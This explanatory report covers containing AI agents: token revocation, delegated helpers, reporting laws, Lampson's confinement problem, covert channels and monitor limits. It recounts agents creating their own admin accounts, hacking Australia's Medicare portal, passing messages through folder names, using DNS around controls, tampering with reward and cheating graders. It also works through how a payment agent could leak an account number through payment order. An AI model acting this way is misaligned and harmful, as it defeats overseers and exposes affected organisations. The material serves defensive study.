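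For an agent that restocks a hospital's medicines, the threshold rises to 83% if a needless stop would cost $10,000 in emergency deliveries and the suspicious order is worth $2,000. The hospital would do better to hold that one order and let the others go through.

### What revocation can't undo

Revoking a permission makes later requests fail, but this can take time, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will accept a revoked ten-minute token until it expires. The gateway therefore needs to check every call against a list of revoked tokens. The authorisation server also has to cancel the refresh token, or the agent's software will use it to get a new access token.

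The agent may also have credentials that nobody gave it. On 26 June, agents that had taken over OpenAI's package store created two administrator accounts for themselves. On 9 July, after the rebuild, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Revoking the shared login that agents started with wouldn't necessarily cancel those accounts or tokens. Other credentials belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face to get them replaced.

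### A payment that timed out

Just before the alert, the agent had asked to pay Penrose Print $400 on an open order. The log shows this:

```
14:02:10   gateway reserves $400 and asks the bank
           to make payment 7741
14:02:40   no reply; gateway records the result as unknown
14:03:30   analyst revokes the agent's token
14:03:45   agent tries payment 7741 again; gateway refuses
```

The refusal means that the agent's second request never reached the bank, but the outcome of the first is still unknown. The bank may have paid but its reply was lost, it may have queued the payment, or it may never have received the request. Revoking the agent's token can't change any of these outcomes, because the gateway sent the request with the company's bank key. For the same reason, any automatic retries by the gateway would continue, so somebody has to turn them off separately.

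The finance manager then asks the bank about payment 7741, using her own login. What she does next depends on the answer:

- **The bank has paid.** She moves the $400 from reserved to confirmed. If the payment was wrong, she asks the bank to recall it, which may depend on Penrose agreeing to return the money.
- **The payment is in a queue.** She asks the bank to cancel it, and keeps the money reserved until the bank confirms.
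- **The bank has no record of it.** The request could still arrive late, so she releases the money only after the bank confirms that it will reject that payment number.
- **The bank doesn't know yet.** She keeps the money reserved and checks the statement the next day.

Until she has an answer, nobody should pay Penrose manually. A clerk could easily make that mistake if Penrose calls to ask where its money is and the clerk can see that the agent is switched off.

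### Helpers, copies and delivered messages

Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes plan. If the accounts agent has given part of the backlog to two helpers, stopping it may leave both of them paying invoices, because they are separate programs with their own tokens. The gateway can prevent this by checking every token in a helper's chain against the revocation list, so that revoking the parent's token also blocks tokens derived from it.

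Revocation is more complicated when agents share a helper. Suppose one helper reads documents for both the accounts agent and a purchasing agent. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as links in a graph. If the company revokes one link, the helper stays available as long as another independent chain of authority reaches it, so the purchasing agent can keep using it. This is the right result if only the accounts agent went wrong. If the helper read a forged invoice and is acting on it, the company has to revoke every link to the helper.

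Revoking access also doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain after access to its source ends. After the agent loses access to the register, bank details may still be in its memory, in a spreadsheet it exported or in the model provider's records. The company can delete its own copies and ask others to delete theirs, but it can't verify that they have. It should replace any exposed password or key, but it has no similar remedy if a rival has seen a supplier's prices.

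Whoever runs the mail system can cancel messages that are still in a queue, but not messages that have been delivered. The best the company can do then is send a prompt correction. After Anthropic found the false murder tip that the Philadelphia police had received, it took nine days to tell them the tip was false.

### OpenAI's response process since July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a new response process, parts of which didn't exist yet when the report came out:

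| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors that alert security and research staff | In place, with notification within 30 minutes as a goal |
| Power for staff on call to end an experiment | In place |
| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | An expectation of staff, which they carry out by hand |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers an alert | In development |
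| A company-wide tool for finding and halting evaluations | In development |
| Severity levels that determine who must respond and how | In development |
| Named people who decide on pauses, isolation, notices and restarts | Promised |

CyberScoop, a security news site, wrote that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, since the company expects people to pause the work.

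By the time of the DNS incident on 20 September, alerts had become much faster than the decisions that followed them. A person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took hours to end the run by hand.

OpenAI also promised to change how it reports incidents to outsiders. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) covers a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI conceded on 5 September that such incidents called for more openness. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company said it would publish a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents in the coming weeks. At that point, OpenAI had known for more than three weeks about a break-in at an Australian government website but hadn't told the Australian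 government.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use its statistics portal to look up totals, such as spending on a type of treatment. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

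The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the Institute's, seemed entirely normal. His account of that contact is hard to reconcile with the documents tabled later,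 which describe the agent's failed attempt to get the Institute's non-public data.

It took three months for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office:

| Stage | Australian dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, from the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Notice, from that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
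| Escalation, from the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Detection was the biggest part of the problem. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search billions of past runs. The Australian side never detected it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

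The 29-day delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

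The email itself caused further delay. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI staff had seen the matter as technical and so wanted to contact technical staff. The news would probably have reached ministers within a day or two if OpenAI had phoned the national cyber security office and then sent a message that began with the break-in.

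Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon opened his testimony with an apology and promised to notify people of breaches immediately and update them regularly. He said OpenAI now notifies people even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. He also said it monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet when forbidden to. He said the alarm helped OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

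If that account is right, the new process takes far less time than the 83 days Services Australia waited. Finding old incidents is still expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. It had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

### Legal duties to report

No Australian law set a deadline for OpenAI's email. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, with these main terms:

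| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
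| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, defined much as in California | A critical safety incident, also much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |

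The definitions matter more than the deadlines. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.
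- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare break-in hurt nobody and exposed no patient records, so it probably wouldn't meet either definition. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious incident involving a serious cybersecurity breach. But all these reports go to a regulator or another public authority, and none of the four provisions would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

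Australia plans to require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted this and all the other recommendations of a government review on 10 November. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that, for now, they decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review asks officials to consider time limits for reports but doesn't create a duty or set a start date.

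The company with the accounts agent has different obligations, because it didn't develop the model and paying invoices probably isn't a high-risk use. If it operates in the EU and the agent leaks personal data, such as a sole trader's bank details, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deadline is the same whether a person or an agent sent the data, and the company can supply missing details later.

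## What access control cannot contain

Many of the failures in the 2026 incidents were mistakes in execution, which more careful work can prevent. Someone left a connection open, gave a package store more access than the sandbox it served, or let a run continue after an alert. Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended.

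Other limits remain even when every control works as designed. Some activity is out of reach. For example, the company's gateway has no effect on an open-weight model that somebody runs elsewhere. The most important limit is that access control does not stop actions that the policy allows.

### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose the finance manager has to drop one of two paper suppliers and asks the accounts agent how their prices have changed. The agent reads the purchase orders and correctly reports that Harlow Paper's prices rose 12% over the year, but leaves out that Penrose Print's rose 19%. The manager drops Harlow, and the company keeps the supplier whose prices rose more.

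The gateway had nothing to refuse, because the agent read only records it was allowed to read and sent the report to the person who asked for it. The gateway would let the report through whether the omission came from a careless summary, an instruction hidden in an invoice or a tendency the model picked up in training. A fixed rule that compared each figure with the orders would also miss the omission, because the only figure in the report is correct. Ordinary software could calculate both price changes, which would be a better way to produce this particular report, but for most reports nobody can list in advance everything a fair one should include.

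*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this limit long before language models. In its example, a customer runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the customer prevents all unauthorised access, the service may leak the data or may not do what its owner advertised. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program, but he noted that the customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence. The finance manager is worse off, because nobody can certify a language model in this way and her report contains no incorrect figure to point to.

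A series of permitted actions can also do harm that none of them would do alone. The accounts agent could pay every invoice on the day it arrives, stay within all its limits and leave the company short of cash for wages. The company could add a rule against this once somebody had thought of it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the safety of single actions, which most existing systems check, from the safety of a whole task. It finds that no current system reliably connects the two at scale.

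### People with wider permissions

The accounts agent can't change Harlow's bank details, but it can flag an invoice for the clerk. Suppose a forged invoice misleads the agent into flagging that Harlow has changed banks and that payments will fail from Friday. The clerk tells the finance manager, who updates the register. The register accepts the change because she has permission to make it, even though she is acting as the forger's confused deputy.

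Calling the number on file would expose the forgery, but the agent's notes have been accurate for a year, so she has reason to skip the call.

Christodorescu and colleagues list a weak human link as a factor in two of the 11 real attacks they studied. The incidents at the AI companies provide less evidence of this danger. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers in July, although they sometimes tried to fool the automated graders. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its break-ins. But the forged invoice can work even if the agent doesn't mean to deceive anyone, because the agent only has to repeat a false claim to someone who trusts it.

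### Leaks that avoid the permitted routes

Most of Lampson's note is about the other danger, leaks. He wanted to confine a program so that it could send information to nobody except its caller, and he sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels.** The program writes something that an outsider can read later. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote messages to each other in the names of folders in the rebuilt package store.
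- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides information in something it has a good reason to send. In Lampson's example, the service sends its owner a bill, and the details of the bill encode some of the customer's data.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that nobody intended to carry information. It might alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, while another program on the same machine measures the slowdowns. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero, though perhaps very slowly.

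The accounts agent has a legitimate channel to every supplier it pays. If eight of Harlow's invoices are due, it can pay them in 8! = 40,320 different orders, and its choice of order can carry this much information:

log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits

Two such batches carry about 30 bits, and an eight-digit account number takes only 27 to encode. If Harlow knows the code and sees the payments arrive in sequence, the agent can send it Penrose's account number by ordering 16 correct payments of genuine invoices.

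Lampson's remedy was "masking", in which the caller, not the confined program, decides what goes into each channel. For example, the gateway could pay all approved invoices at 16:00 in order of their due dates. For covert channels, Lampson suggested slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. A customer who found this too wasteful could instead accept some leakage and limit its rate.

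He also gave a rule that applies to OpenAI's package store. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer has to confine that program too.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" shows through examples that a system can enforce its access rules perfectly and still leak information. It doesn't prove that leaks are inevitable. Lampson argued that somebody could list the channels and block each one, though doing so would have drawbacks, but he doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

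### Whether a permission can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a right can ever reach a cell of the access matrix that doesn't have it now. In their model, a fixed list of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it can add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects.

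Suppose the company has these two rules:

1. An agent that can read a folder may create a helper that can also read it.
2. A helper may share any folder it can read with other agents on the same project.

The accounts agent creates a helper and assigns it to the project for the office move. The purchasing agent is also on that project, so the helper can give it the payment records. The rules that allow these steps each seem reasonable, but together they let the purchasing agent get access that the company may not have expected it to have.

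Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every list of commands and every starting access matrix, whether a particular right can leak. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. They showed how to write commands that make an access matrix imitate any such machine. Each subject stands for a square of the tape, and rights record the symbols, the machine's position and its current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no procedure can predict every leak.

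The problem is easier for restricted systems. If every command makes only one change, a procedure can always find the answer, though Harrison and colleagues thought such systems too limited to be realistic. If no command can create subjects or objects, a procedure also exists but may be too slow to use. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year where the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main result still holds.

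Despite this result, a particular system may still be safe, and it may still be possible to check it. The accounts agent's matrix is easy to check because the agent can't copy its rights or create helpers on its own authority. If the company lets agents create other agents and pass permissions to them, it should keep the rules simple enough to analyse, because no tool can analyse every possible set of rules.

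### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. These are policies that can be checked on each run separately, and every violation of them happens at a definite point in the run and can't be undone by anything later.

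Here is how this applies to four policies the company might want:

| Policy | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no email after reading a purchase order | Yes | The first such email is a definite violation |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No | The agent might still pay tomorrow, so a violation is never certain |
| Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | No | The violation has a definite date, but halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
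| Reveal nothing to Harlow about Penrose's prices | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different |

The last policy is about information flow. Suppose Harlow asks for a price rise and the agent replies "no". If the agent would have said "yes" had Penrose charged more, Harlow can learn something about Penrose's prices from the reply. The monitor sees only the run in which the agent said "no", so it can't tell whether the answer depended on those prices. But it can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on emailing Harlow after reading Penrose's orders. Label systems also enforce stricter rules than the policy requires, which is one reason they block harmless work.

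The theorem doesn't cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, as CaMeLoT does. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also cites later work on monitors that can enforce more policies by holding back an action and releasing it afterwards. The company's gateway does something similar when it holds a payment for approval.

A monitor also has to recognise the actions it is meant to stop. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including ways deep in the system. OpenAI's agent found one of these when it used DNS to reach a chatbot. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor can stop every forbidden sequence of actions without stopping any permitted one only if some procedure can always tell which sequences are forbidden. For a rule against misleading the finance manager, nobody has even defined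 exactly which reports are forbidden.

### Where to put the effort

Security researchers and AI developers disagree about how to divide their effort between limits outside the model and the model's own behaviour.

Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in an SC Media column for limits enforced from outside the agent. He distinguishes expecting an agent to follow a policy from having a control that stops it. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read records and propose corrections, but he thinks it should need separate authorisation to change bank details or make a payment, even if it concludes that this would resolve a discrepancy. Karliner has a commercial interest because he sells security for agents, but Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar case on technical grounds. They argue that an attacker can search for the few inputs on which a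 mostly reliable model fails.

The best argument for access control is that an outside limit works even if no one understands the model. The payment service blocks payments to an unregistered supplier whether the agent is careless, fooled or malicious. Uppala's comparison of an instruction with a proxy showed that an outside limit has the same advantage when it restricts an agent's choice of tools.

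Anthropic argues for working on models' behaviour because containment and monitoring, which it considers critical, don't address why a model took a dangerous action. It later added that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. Two strong arguments support this approach. First, outside limits cover only harms that somebody has described, so the honesty of the supplier report depends on the agent. Second, capable models find gaps, as OpenAI's agents did within two days of the package store's repair.

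People who favour outside limits can point out that Anthropic's tests before release didn't detect misalignment this severe, so the company couldn't have known that its training had failed. Those who want to improve the AI's behaviour can reply that an outside limit needs a clear policy, and Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that users' requests to agents are often too vague to provide one.

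Christodorescu and colleagues want to combine the approaches, and Anthropic is working on both. The case for outside enforcement is stronger when someone can state the limit precisely, as with payments, because testers can check it directly. For the supplier report, the company has to rely on the agent's behaviour and on people who check its work, so the finance manager should get a second source before an expensive decision.

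### The effect of OpenAI's production prompt

OpenAI has published evidence that a model's instructions and surrounding software can change its behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Researchers usually run models with short, generic system prompts (standing instructions). In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the prompt and software of either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product.

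This is a large benefit from a fairly cheap change. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI also gives only the ratio between the rates. If the model originally compromised such systems in 20% of runs, for example, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%. The chance of at least one case in 1,000 independent runs would then be:

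1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 86%

One case may be enough to cause an incident, since OpenAI's agents shared the credentials they found. With the better prompt, other controls would have far fewer attempts to stop, but there is no guarantee that any particular run would be without one.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic attributes the three break-ins it has studied in depth to two faults in its models, biased reasoning and recklessness. It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness as continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. To examine these faults, its researchers restarted models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence the models were given.

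Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, but its actions didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead with the attack much less often. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. These results suggest that a clear statement of scope might have stopped Opus 4.7 but can't be relied on with every model.

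Anthropic also recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true this time, so the real-world rate could be quite different.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it suspects that training tasks which reward cheating contributed. It tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the other models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the break-ins. Anthropic is also judging its own models, though METR's independent investigation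 will provide a check.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own training. It asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the setup to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. Poor containment during training can therefore worsen a model's behaviour, because rewarding an agent for getting round a limit makes it more likely to try again. Closing such gaps should appeal to both sides of the dispute.

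### When layers fail together

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because no single one is completely reliable. Suppose two layers each fail to stop 1% of harmful actions. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The result depends heavily on the last term:

| Chance that the second layer fails when the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
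|---|---|
| 1%, if they fail independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing, even though it stops 99% of harmful actions when tested alone. Layers often share a weakness. Mythos 5 mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, and that belief also misled the monitor that read its reasoning. Similarly, an agent and a reviewer built on the same model may both accept the same forged invoice.

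Repeated attempts weaken layers too. OpenAI argues that agents facing independent controls have to get past all of them simultaneously, but this is true only if a partial success doesn't last. If each attempt has a 1% chance against each layer and an agent has to beat both at once, it will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can keep its access past the first layer while it works on the second, it will need about 200. The company therefore has to notice a failed layer and repair it before the next one fails.

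Two of the accounts agent's layers of control can fail together because they rely on the same supplier register. The gateway checks each payment against the register, and the approval request sent to the finance manager shows details taken from it. If she has entered a forger's bank account there, the payment will pass the gateway's check and the account will appear correct in the approval request. A daily limit set at the bank would still cap the loss, because it doesn't depend on the company's records.
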